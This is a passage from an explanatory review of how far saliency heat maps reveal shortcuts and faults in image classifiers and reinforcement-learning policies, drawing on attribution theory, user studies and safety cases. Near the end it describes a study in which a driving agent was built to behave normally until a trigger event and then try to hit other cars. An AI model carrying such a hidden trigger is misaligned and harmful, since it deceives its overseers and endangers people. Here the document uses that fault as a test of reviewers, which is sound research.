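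For each shortcut, the researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to name simple shapes. The shortcuts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and noise over the whole image. They trained the detector on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. The table shows its accuracy with integrated gradients maps. The columns headed "unaffected" cover the hardest images, which do not contain the signal and belong to classes that never had it in training.

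| Planted shortcut | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, unaffected | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The maps therefore contained information about the shortcut even when the shortcut was absent from the image. On the 3D shapes, the detector almost always identified the kind of network correctly. Cardozo and colleagues say that people could see no obvious sign of the fault in those maps. Their result is compatible with the failure of the 200 participants, because a heat map can contain a clue that a reviewer cannot recognise.

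Tests like this, on networks with known faults, can show how far to trust a reassuring map. But the detector had a large advantage over someone searching for an unknown shortcut, because it learned from 140 labelled networks and the faulty ones all had the shortcut it later had to find. The researchers trained a new detector for each shortcut and did not test whether one trained to find squares could find stripes. They also tuned the networks' training to maximise reliance on the shortcut, and a shortcut that a policy picks up by accident may have a weaker effect.

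To build such a detector for the warehouse, the developer would have to train dozens of policies that stop for orange gloves and dozens that don't. A developer who already suspected that the policy relied on the gloves could instead put a bare hand in the bin and see whether the policy stops.

### A marker whose position is known

Heat maps do much better when someone knows where to look. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook with working code, trained a small network to tell cats from cars in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. A second network saw the same photographs, but with a white 5 by 5 marker in the top-left corner of every car. (According to the preface, an AI model wrote most of the book, and the experiment is a classroom demonstration and not a research study.)

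The normal network was right 86.5% of the time on ordinary test images and 83.5% on marked ones. The network with the shortcut scored 63.0% on ordinary images and 98.0% on marked ones. A developer whose test images all came from the same source as the training images would have preferred the faulty network.

Birchfield then counted how often the hottest point of a map fell inside the 25 pixels of the marker's position:

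| Network | Test images | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Marked | 0% | 0% |
| With the shortcut | Marked | 96% | 100% |
| With the shortcut | Clean | 56% | 92% |

On marked images, both methods separated the two networks almost perfectly, without the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found. However, Birchfield recorded only the hottest point on each map, while SSIM compares whole maps, so a faint glow on the marker would not count as a false alarm in Birchfield's test.

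The clean images have no marker to highlight, but the gradient can still be large in an empty corner if brightening that corner would make the network more likely to answer "car". In these images, 56% of the gradient peaks fell in the marker's position, which covers about 2% of a CIFAR-10 image. This suggests that a shortcut with a fixed position can leave a trace in maps of ordinary images. A reviewer who saw many maps peak in the same empty corner would have good reason to investigate, even without knowing about the marker.

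The 92% figure for Grad-CAM is less certain. Grad-CAM's final ReLU can leave a map completely blank, and common Python functions for finding the position of the largest value in an array return the first position if all the values are equal. In an image, that is the top-left corner, where the marker had been. Birchfield does not say how the count treated blank maps, so some of the 92% may not be real hot spots. The table also has no row for the normal network on clean images, which would show how often the peak falls in that corner without any shortcut.

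Even if every peak is real, the clean-image result does not show that the maps would identify the shortcut. Someone who saw a hot corner could not tell from it that the feature was a white square, or that the network associated the square with "car". The experiment also used one marker that never moved. An orange glove can be anywhere in the bin, so the maps for a policy that relied on it would have no single empty spot to keep highlighting, and a background blur has no position.

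### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

These experiments do not rule out that a better saliency method would solve the problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large group of methods, those that are both complete and linear, cannot offer a general guarantee.

A method is complete if its scores for an input $x$ add up to the difference between the network's output for $x$ and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image:

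$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, and $X$ is drawn from the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that adds a feature to many subsets of the other features and averages the change in output. Both properties sound desirable, especially completeness, which seems to ensure that the method assigns exactly the right total amount of credit.

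The trouble is that completeness concerns the difference between the input and the baseline, while a developer usually wants to know what will happen if something changes slightly. Suppose $x$ measures how orange a glove is, the baseline is 0, the glove in the image has $x = 1$, and $f(x)$ is the score for "stop". With only one feature, completeness forces its attribution to be $f(1) - f(0)$. The table compares four policies:

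| Score for "stop" | Attribution | Slope at $x = 1$ | Score at $x = 1$ | Score at $x = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| $3x - 2x^2$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| $0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x - x^2$ | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.11 |

Integrated gradients gives both $x$ and $3x - 2x^2$ an attribution of 1, so their heat maps would be identical. But a slightly more orange glove raises the score for "stop" under $x$ and lowers it under $3x - 2x^2$. The attributions match because integrated gradients averages the slope from the baseline to the input. For $3x - 2x^2$, the slope is $3 - 4x$, which falls from 3 to −1 and averages 1.

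The other two functions matter more when a map looks reassuring. Both give the glove an attribution of zero, so it would appear blank on the map. But only one policy ignores how orange the glove is. The other becomes less likely to stop as the orange deepens.

### What the theorem claims, and how the proof works

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a test with two possible answers, for example that the policy ignores small changes in glove colour or that it responds to them. Specificity is the probability of correctly passing a policy that ignores colour, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly flagging one that responds to it. Both refer to the worst case among all the policies that the developer might have. The theorem states that for any test based only on a complete and linear attribution,

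$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A reviewer who ignored the heat map and flagged policies by coin toss would have 50% sensitivity and 50% specificity, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem needs two further conditions. First, the baseline must include values outside the small range of changes the developer is asking about. A black image meets this condition if the question is about slightly different shades of orange. Second, the set of possible networks must include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent such functions.

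The proof builds two networks that behave differently near the input but get the same attribution. Suppose we want the score for "stop" to fall as $x$ rises from 0.9 to 1.1, so we set it to $2 - x$ in that range. At the input, $x = 1$, the score is 1. To get an attribution of 1, we need a score of 0 at the baseline, so we draw a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, where the two pieces join. If we wanted an attribution of 5, we would start the line at $-4$ instead, and the behaviour near the input would not change.

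Linearity lets the researchers do this for one feature without disturbing the others, and completeness makes the attribution depend only on the difference from the baseline. They can therefore build two networks that have the same attribution but different answers to the developer's question. A test that uses only the attribution can't distinguish them, so it flags the network it should pass as often as the one it should flag. The proof also covers groups of features, so scoring patches instead of single pixels does not avoid the problem.

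This result concerns the worst case and does not show that training produces such networks. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is not confined to rare cases. For a family of very simple curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution differed from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked whether attributions predicted the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. The accuracy of SHAP and integrated gradients was close to that of guessing in almost every case.

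On some of the tabular datasets, three simpler methods did much better than guessing: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, and LIME, which fits a linear approximation around the input. On the three image datasets, every method was close to guessing. But the researchers tested individual pixels, and one pixel rarely has much effect on an image classifier. A reviewer looks at whole regions, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a heat map predicts the effect of removing a glove.

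### Does the theorem cover Grad-CAM?

The theorem does not apply to Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM is not complete. In the earlier example with a 2 by 2 feature map, the score for "stop" was 2, but the Grad-CAM scores were 2 and 1, which add up to 3. *GRALIS* (2026) also states that Grad-CAM lacks completeness, and *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025) traces this to averaging gradients over the grid.

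Grad-CAM falls outside the theorem because its averaging step breaks completeness, but the same step also makes it highlight regions a network cannot use. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) gives another example, a function that compares two images but ignores the left half of one of them. Grad-CAM still gave credit to the left half, while methods based on the same principles as SHAP and integrated gradients correctly gave it none.

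*Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the plain gradient is not complete either. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, unlike complete and linear methods, it can reliably show whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature. The slopes in the table above do distinguish the policies, but the guarantee does not extend to large changes.

The theorem doesn't automatically cover layer-wise relevance propagation, the main method in the study of recoloured Breakout bricks. It requires linearity and scores that add up to the difference from a baseline, but this method's scores are meant to add up to the network's output.

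### Running the network many times

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that developers state the exact question they want answered, then answer it by running the network on many altered inputs. To find out whether the score for "stop" depends on the colour of the glove, a developer would randomly vary the colour within a chosen range, run the policy on each edited image and check whether the score changes.

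The researchers calculated how many runs this takes. They assume a limit $L$ on how fast the output can change as the features change. Suppose the developer varies $p$ features at random within a range of width $\delta$, and wants to detect any network whose output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in that range. After $n$ runs, the probability of detecting it is

$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{p}\right)^{n}$$

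and the test never flags a network whose output does not change. The formula works because the output cannot jump. If it changes by $\varepsilon$ at one point, it must also change a little at nearby points, and the expression in the inner brackets is the share of the range, along each feature, that those points cover.

With $L = 1$, a range of 5% and a change in output of 1%, the inner fraction is 0.4. For one feature, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the formula gives about 22,000 runs for a 90% chance, which the researchers round to 20,000. That many runs is practical for a policy, because each run processes one edited image and the robot doesn't have to move. For 20 features, it would take about 210 million runs.

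Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no strategy can do much better than repeated runs in the worst case without knowing more about the network. Repeated runs can settle a question about glove colour that integrated gradients cannot, but only if someone thinks to ask it. A camera image has thousands of pixels, too many for the developer to vary independently in the hope of finding a shortcut by chance.

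## People judging agents from heat maps

A heat map can affect a deployment decision only through the person who reads it, so several research teams have tested whether people judge agents better with heat maps than without them. The most encouraging result comes from a test with a planted fault that was easy to see.

### Hint pixels in Breakout

Greydanus and colleagues gave some Atari agents a way to cheat. They marked a strong "expert" agent's most probable action in a few pixels at the top of each frame, then trained new agents to predict the expert's actions from those frames. Control agents had the same training, but their hint pixels were random, so they had to learn from the game itself.

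The researchers trained overfit agents and control agents in three games and stopped after three million frames, when every agent scored at or above a human baseline. They could not tell the overfit agents from the control agents by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games.

They then surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. Each student watched videos of one overfit and one control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. After each pair of videos, the students said which agent had the more robust strategy:

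| What the students watched | Control agent (correct) | Overfit agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 35.5% | 48.4% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency | 58.1% | 25.8% | 16.1% |

The students also said what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. Without the maps, 67.7% thought the overfit agent used the ball. With the maps, 67.7% correctly named the hint pixels.

These results suggest that heat maps can help non-experts notice a fault that is invisible in ordinary play. But every student saw the plain videos first, and no separate group watched them twice, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. Whether chance could explain the rise from 11 to 18 correct answers depends on how many students switched in each direction, which the paper does not report. Chance is an unlikely explanation if seven students switched to the right answer and none switched away,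 but quite plausible if twelve switched to it and five switched away.

The fault was also unusually easy to recognise, because the hint pixels stayed in one place, away from the action, and had no legitimate role in the game. The students could compare the faulty agent with a sound control agent. Even so, 13 of the 31 did not pick the control agent after seeing the maps.

### Which moments people see

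A reviewer can't watch everything an agent does, so someone has to choose which moments to show. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, separated the effect of that choice from the effect of adding heat maps. (Tobias Huber also led the benchmark of perturbation methods on Atari agents.)

They trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One had the normal reward, one earned points only for eating power pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. For each agent, they made a video summary of five short clips. Some participants saw clips chosen at random from the agent's play. Others saw clips of moments when the choice of action mattered most, according to the agent's own forecasts:

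$$I(s) = Q_{\text{best}}(s) - Q_{\text{second}}(s)$$

Here $Q_{\text{best}}$ and $Q_{\text{second}}$ are the highest and second-highest forecast returns among the actions available in state $s$. If the warehouse policy forecasts a return of 8 for "stop" and −2 for its next-best action, the moment scores 10, whereas forecasts of 5.1 for moving left and 5 for moving right give a score of only 0.1. The method also skips moments that look too similar to those already in the summary.

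The researchers randomly assigned 133 people recruited online to four groups. Two groups saw the clips with heat maps made by a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, and two saw them without. In the first task, participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, and lost points for wrong choices. In the second, they chose which of two agents should play for them, and earned a bonus if they picked the one that scored more. The researchers used this choice to measure appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches what the agent can do.

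| Clips | Heat maps | Average score for picking objects | Correct choices between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Choosing important moments significantly improved the object scores, with or without heat maps, and significantly improved the choices between agents when there were no maps (p = 0.014). Adding heat maps made no significant difference to either task. The result closest to significance was the rise from 54% to 65% with random clips (p = 0.062).

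With random clips, the group with heat maps had a lower object score. The researchers tested only for improvement, and the p-value of 0.965 means the data pointed fairly strongly the other way. They had not predicted this, so it is only a hint that maps of unimportant moments can mislead people.

Participants also described each agent's strategy in their own words. Among those shown important moments, the group that also saw heat maps wrote somewhat more accurate descriptions (p = 0.088), mainly because more of them noticed that the agents attended to the area around Pac-Man. A heat map can therefore help people see where an agent gets its information without helping them choose the better agent.

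People rarely used the maps, which was part of the problem. Fewer than a third of participants' explanations for their answers in the first task mentioned the highlighting, and even fewer did in the second. In pilot studies, some people misread widely spread attention as the sign of a good agent, when the agent had not yet learned what was important. The maps themselves may also have been part of the problem, because the researchers found in their own checks that the maps hardly changed with the action being explained.

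### Understanding an agent without choosing better

*Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) reports two later studies with the same game. In one, with 159 participants after screening, the agents had separate outputs for each source of reward. Instead of heat maps, people saw bar charts of each agent's expected return from pills, power pills and ghosts. The charts greatly improved how well people could work out what each agent preferred (p < 0.001).

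In the other study, people saw edited game images that would have made the agent choose a different action. The 23 people who saw images from Huber's own method averaged 1.65 correct answers out of 3 about the agents' strategies, compared with 0.8 for the 30 people who saw no edited images. But they were no better at choosing which agent would survive longer or score more points.

Huber suggests that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can earn very large rewards by eating ghosts, but people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more. Similarly, a reviewer might work out that the warehouse policy stops for orange gloves and still misjudge the danger, which depends on how often people reach in without them.

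The thesis concludes that no explanation of individual decisions significantly improved appropriate trust, although the bar-chart study did not measure appropriate trust. It also argues that saliency maps could be a useful debugging tool for AI experts. The evidence for this is weak. In the first study, participants with AI training chose between agents more accurately with maps than without, but the four groups included only 17 such participants in total.

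People's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for these measurements. Participants who saw the edited images understood the agents better, but they were less satisfied than those who saw none.

### Guessing what an agent is trying to do

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested something closer to a safety review. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. They then showed 100 people a game image with an explanation and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each kind of explanation. Guessing among the four goals would be right 25% of the time. The heat maps came from SARFA, the method that Puri and colleagues designed to focus on the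 chosen action. The table counts "confident" and "very confident" answers together.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confident answers | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Forecast of the agent's next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Heat map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

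People did no better than chance with the heat maps, yet they were confident in nearly half of their answers. For all four goals, the most common answer was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, the most common answer was that it was trying to eat dots. A reviewer who made the same mistake when checking a real robot would approve a policy that was trying to fail.

The comparison favours the videos, because a video shows what the agent does next, while SARFA explains a single action. Several participants also found the survey or the explanations confusing. Heat maps could therefore still be useful for some questions, but the study does show that people can be confident about an agent's goal when the map has not helped them identify it.

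### Predicting failures

People who can identify an agent's goal may still be unable to predict when it will fail. Huber and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people predicted a game-playing agent's next action, and neither found a clear advantage for saliency maps.

There is more evidence on image classifiers. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that compared maps with no maps, 55% found that maps improved performance, 30% that they worsened it and 70% that they had no effect, with some studies reporting more than one of these results. Five studies asked people to predict whether the classifier would be right. Maps helped in two, did not help in two, and in the fifth helped only when the classifier was wrong.

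The benefits were most consistent when people were looking for a bias or a bug, which is encouraging for a safety check. But those studies include the one by Adebayo and colleagues, in which people who saw maps became more cautious about a faulty classifier but didn't firmly reject it. Only about 6% of the 68 studies involved AI experts, so the review offers little evidence about the engineers who would normally inspect a policy.

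*xSRL* (2024) comes closer to the question a developer faces, though it did not test heat maps. In its user studies, people judged, among other things, whether safe and unsafe navigation agents would reach their goals safely. With explanations of individual risky moments, they were right 69% of the time for safe agents but only 48% for unsafe ones. With explanations of the agent's overall behaviour, the figures were 74% and 60%. An average over all the agents would have hidden this difference between safe and unsafe ones.

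### A pedestrian on a crossing

Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes, and to stop looking once one has found that support. Suppose a driving policy brakes in a frame that shows a pedestrian on a zebra crossing, and the heat map is hottest over the pedestrian's legs. A reviewer who expects the policy to brake for people will think the map looks right. But the hot spot also covers the stripes beneath the pedestrian, and the policy may have learned to brake for crossings. More maps of pedestrians on crossings would not show which of the two it had learned to brake for.

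A less reassuring map might not change the reviewer's mind either. If the hot spot were only on the stripes, the reviewer could reason that a good driver watches the crossing because people step onto it. The hint pixels in Breakout could not be explained away like this.

One protection is to write down, before seeing the heat map, what result would count against the policy. For this driving policy, it is hard to name a map that would count against it but easy to name a behaviour, such as failing to brake for someone who steps out between parked cars, or braking for an empty crossing.

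Müller describes evidence of both parts of this bias. When a map highlights informative areas, people tend to infer that the classifier is correct, and they may agree with its mistakes. In one study, AI experts who found an apparent problem in a few examples stopped looking for more problems. A heat map that exposes one real fault could therefore make a reviewer less likely to find others.

### Testing whether heat maps improve the decision

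To test whether heat maps improve deployment decisions, researchers would need to have reviewers approve or reject policies, then compare their decisions with how those policies behave in conditions the reviewers have not seen. The set should include both sound policies and policies with various faults, and the reviewers should not know how many are faulty.

Some existing studies use parts of this design. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not, then tested whether they could recognise the causes of an agent's failures. Random assignment avoids the problem of the second look in the Breakout survey. But diagnosing a past failure is easier than anticipating one, because the reviewer knows there is something to find.

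*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a study in which 13 people looked for a hidden fault in a driving agent. The researchers built the agent to behave normally until a particular event, after which it tried to hit other cars. Eight participants looked for the trigger by searching for clips with a query tool, and five watched video summaries. A fault like this is a good test for heat maps because it does not appear in ordinary driving, but 13 people are too few to estimate how often reviewers would miss it.

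The number of decisions needed is fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ in the rate of missed faults, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

decisions about faulty policies, where $p$ is the average rate in the two groups. If heat maps reduced missed faults from 50% to 40%, then $p = 0.45$ and $d = 0.1$, so each group would need about 400. Forty reviewers could supply these by judging ten faulty policies each, though one reviewer's decisions tend to resemble each other, so the true number would be higher. The study would also need enough sound policies to measure false alarms, because reviewers can miss fewer faults simply by rejecting more of everything.

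Another group should see convincing maps that contain no information about the policy, such as maps drawn from a copy of the policy with random weights. If this group did as well as the group with real maps, the benefit would have come from reviewers looking at the scenes more carefully. If it approved more faulty policies than reviewers with no maps, that would show a convincing map can itself make decisions worse.

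For a developer with limited time, the fairest test would compare people using heat maps with a group that spends the same hours changing the scene and watching what the policy does. Heat maps could be more useful than no explanation and still be a worse use of that time than these experiments.

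## Heat maps in engineering safety processes, and the advice to use Grad-CAM sparingly

The best argument for heat maps as a routine check is that software can screen them, so engineers don't have to look at every one. Grad-CAM takes little compute, so a developer who retrains a policy every week could have software generate maps for thousands of test images each time and alert an engineer only when something looks odd. A sudden rise in odd maps after retraining would be worth investigating even if many of the individual maps were wrong.

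### An automatic check in a pedestrian underpass

*Test Automation with Grad-CAM Heatmaps* (Borg, Jabangwe and colleagues, 2021) proposed a check like this for an image classifier. A fixed camera recorded 90 minutes of video in an underpass in Helsingborg, Sweden, and the classifier sorted the frames into four classes: pedestrian, dog walker, bicyclist or empty. It correctly classified about 80% of 110 daytime test images.

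To run the check, someone draws a box around the person in each test image. Software compares the box with the Grad-CAM map, and the test fails if the heat falls outside the box, even if the network gave the right answer. In one example, the network correctly identified a pedestrian with 98.9% confidence, but the heat was outside the box. A larger box makes the test more lenient, and an exact outline of the person makes it stricter.

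The researchers wrote the software that draws the maps but had only planned the automatic comparison. They therefore had no figures for missed faults or false alarms, and their evidence comes from maps they inspected by eye.

The most useful map came from a night-time image in which the network mistook a pedestrian for a bicyclist. The map highlighted the curb. The researchers checked the training images and found that several pictures of bicyclists had a dark puddle along the curb. They suspected that the network had learned to associate the puddle with bicyclists and that the sharper shadows at night looked like water.

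This gave the team a specific problem to fix in the training data. But they already knew the network often failed at night, so the map helped explain a known fault rather than reveal a new one. They also didn't test the explanation, for example by adding a puddle to a daytime picture of an empty underpass.

The researchers also averaged the maps over the whole test set. The average map was hot in the top right corner, where they found nothing relevant in the training images. They took this as another sign of bias, but it may have been an error in the map, because Grad-CAM can highlight image regions the network does not use.

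The check would miss any shortcut inside the box. In one image, the network labelled a dog walker a bicyclist with 99.6% confidence, and the heat was around the dog. This map would have passed if the box had covered both the walker and the dog. An accuracy test would catch that mistake because the label is wrong, but neither the check nor an accuracy test would catch a warehouse policy that stops for orange gloves rather than hands if every hand in the test images wears an orange glove. The check also can't assess images of an empty underpass, because they have no box to compare with the heat.

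The check could also reject sound networks. The software shrank each image from 1920 by 1080 pixels to 224 by 224, so a distant bicyclist 40 pixels wide would become about 5 pixels wide. A coarse Grad-CAM hot spot could easily miss a box that small. The check would also reject a policy that sensibly monitors an empty space for approaching objects, as the Space Invaders agent did.

A team that chose its saliency method by how often the maps pass might pick Grad-CAM over the more accurate HiResCAM. In Draelos and Carin's tests, Grad-CAM's maps fitted objects slightly better.

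### Looking for weak points in a lunar lander

The underpass check requires someone to decide in advance where the heat should be. A toolkit called ARLIN, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, instead looks for moments when an agent did badly or was unsure what to do. Tapley, Gatesman and colleagues (2023), in *Utilizing Explainability Techniques for Reinforcement Learning Model Assurance*, describe how it works:

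1. ARLIN runs the policy and records every observation, action and reward, along with internal values such as the action probabilities and the forecast return.
2. It groups similar moments into clusters. It can also plot the moments on a two-dimensional chart, where similar ones appear close together.
3. It calculates each cluster's average reward, forecast return and confidence, meaning the probability the policy gave to its preferred action.
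4. It draws a graph of how the policy moves from one cluster to another and which actions take it there.

ARLIN does not draw heat maps over the input. The researchers demonstrated it on a publicly available agent for LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. They guessed from the averages what was happening in some of the clusters, then looked at images from those clusters:

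| Part of the episode | Averages for the cluster | What the images showed |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | High confidence, low reward, forecast near zero | The lander moving left to get between the flags |
| End | Low forecast, low reward | A crash that the agent's forecast had anticipated |
| End | High forecast, low reward | The lander drifting off the screen, which the forecast had not anticipated |

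The third row is the most useful for a safety check. If the warehouse policy forecast a return of 8 just before receiving a penalty of −10, the developer could go straight to the moment when the arm moved with a hand in the bin. The graph would show which actions led to that moment.

Other signals are harder to interpret. Tapley and colleagues note that low confidence can mean that the policy had little training in a situation, that the situation is difficult, or that the choice of action makes no difference.

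ARLIN's main limitation is that it analyses only what happened while it was recording. If every worker wore orange gloves during those runs, no cluster would contain a bare hand. The demonstration also covers only one agent, and the researchers did not fix the weakness or show that finding it prevented a failure.

### The evidence for an emergency braking system

Borg, Jabangwe and colleagues planned to try their heat-map check next on a system that brakes for pedestrians. The safety case for that system, called SMIRK, came out the following year. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, list 34 items that make up theirs, and none of them is a saliency map. (The paper does contain two heat maps, but they show the positions and sizes of pedestrians in the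 dataset.)

SMIRK uses radar and two neural networks to decide when a car should brake, rather than a policy trained by reward. The radar detects objects that the car will hit within four seconds, and the first network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The second network, the safety cage, rejects objects that look too different from the training data. If the first network finds a pedestrian and the safety cage does not reject it, the car brakes as hard as it can.

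The team identified two hazards, which were failing to brake for a pedestrian and braking when there was no pedestrian. They set numerical limits related to each one. Engineers who had not helped to develop the detector then tested it on 208,884 simulated images that had played no part in its training:

| Measurement | Limit | Detector alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
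| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images, within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |

The detector needed the safety cage to meet the limit on false detections, but the cage also made it miss about 18 times as many pedestrians within 50 metres.

Nearly all the extra misses involved men. Across all distances, the cage raised the number of images with a missed man from 54 to 2,600, and the number with a missed woman from 74 to 87. There were about 69,000 images of each, so the system with the cage missed 3.8% of men and 0.13% of women. A heat map of the detector could have looked perfect on these images, because the detector had found the men before the cage rejected them. The gap is visible only because the team reported results separately for each group of pedestrians.

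The team also tested the whole system in 38 simulated scenarios, 25 with a pedestrian and 13 with a simple shape such as a cone or a cube. They chose the scenarios to cover pairs of conditions, such as a fast car with a running pedestrian, because testing every combination would have taken 2,754 scenarios. They then repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings.

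SMIRK never braked for a shape, and it braked for the pedestrian at the first opportunity in all 25 original pedestrian scenarios. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which had barely slowed from 16 metres per second when they collided. SMIRK met its requirement in both scenarios, because it was only required to brake when a collision was imminent. A heat map could not have predicted these collisions, because the network had recognised the pedestrians and the car had too little room to stop.

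The safety case therefore rests mainly on measured requirements, independent test images and scenarios run on the complete system. Its main weakness is that the simulator contains only what the team puts in it, so SMIRK encountered few kinds of non-pedestrian objects. The team warns against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### What official guidance asks for

Aviation guidance also distinguishes between test evidence and explanations. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably in its declared conditions. Assurance includes verification, robustness testing, performance monitoring and checks on the training data. EASA describes transparency and explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand the system, including what it is intended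 to do.

EASA says these themes are most useful when considered together. As EASA describes them, a heat map might help someone understand a system, but it would not replace the tests that assurance requires.

The detailed rules were still in development at the end of 2025. EASA is basing them on its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, and they are meant to respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), Level 1 means AI that assists people and Level 2 means AI that works with them. Neither level describes a robot arm that runs unsupervised. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

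Medical regulators give developers less guidance on explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 studies of AI that analyses microscope images of tissue. It reports that neither the US Food and Drug Administration nor the European CE-mark system specifies how much evidence about explanations is enough.

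They also cite a panel of 37 experts on AI tests for cancer. The panel considered good performance and the ability to work on new data essential, and explainability recommended but not essential. Innani and colleagues take the middle position that explanations are not always necessary but can help build trust, especially for high-stakes decisions.

### Published advice, method by method

Published advice on Grad-CAM is closer to "use it with caution" than to "use it sparingly". In their 2025 IJCAI paper, Taimeskhanov and colleagues wrote that methods in the Grad-CAM family "should be used with caution", although HiResCAM passed their test. Innani and colleagues' recommendations, published in August 2026, are more detailed and depend on what the user wants to know:

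| Method | Recommended use | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and attention maps | A quick first look at whether the model focuses on relevant tissue or on something like a pen mark | Compare the maps with regions marked by experts, and check them across scanners and hospitals |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients | Estimating how much each region contributed | Report settings such as the reference image, and measure faithfulness |
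| SHAP | Models whose inputs already have a clear meaning, such as cell counts | Generally choose another method for models that work on raw image patches |
| Occlusion and RISE | Testing whether a region affects the output | Use realistic changes, such as blurring, and avoid solid blocks of colour |
| Concept activation (TCAV) | Checking whether the model responds to a feature that pathologists recognise | Compare the results with expert annotations and across hospitals |
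| Counterfactual images | Finding the smallest change that would alter the prediction | Keep the edited tissue biologically realistic |

Innani and colleagues recommend reporting at least one gradient method and one perturbation method, and describing any disagreement between them. For the warehouse policy, the developer could draw a Grad-CAM map for "stop" and then blur parts of the image to see whether the score changes. If both methods pointed to the hand, the developer could be more confident that the policy used that region, but still wouldn't know whether it was responding to the hand or the orange glove.

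They conclude that visualisations are valuable for exploration and debugging but "insufficient for clinical deployment or regulatory approval". Atrey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for Atari agents.

Innani and colleagues suggest that visual maps might be enough for low-risk uses, such as initial slide screening. For high-risk uses, they want regulators to require several methods and tests at different sites. A robot arm that works near people's hands belongs in the high-risk group. It also needs a kind of testing that a slide classifier does not, because each movement changes the policy's next input.

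### When a cheap check is worth running

Taimeskhanov and colleagues' finding justifies caution about how much a developer concludes from a heat map, but it does not show that drawing fewer maps would make a policy safer.

One reason to use maps sparingly is that someone has to investigate the alarms. Suppose the warehouse developer runs the box test on 1,000 images after each training run, and 3% of the maps fail even when the policy is sound. At ten minutes each, the 30 false alarms would take an engineer five hours after every run. The team might soon ignore the alarms or enlarge the boxes until the alarms stopped. It would be more practical to track the failure rate and investigate only if it jumped, say from 3% to 9%.

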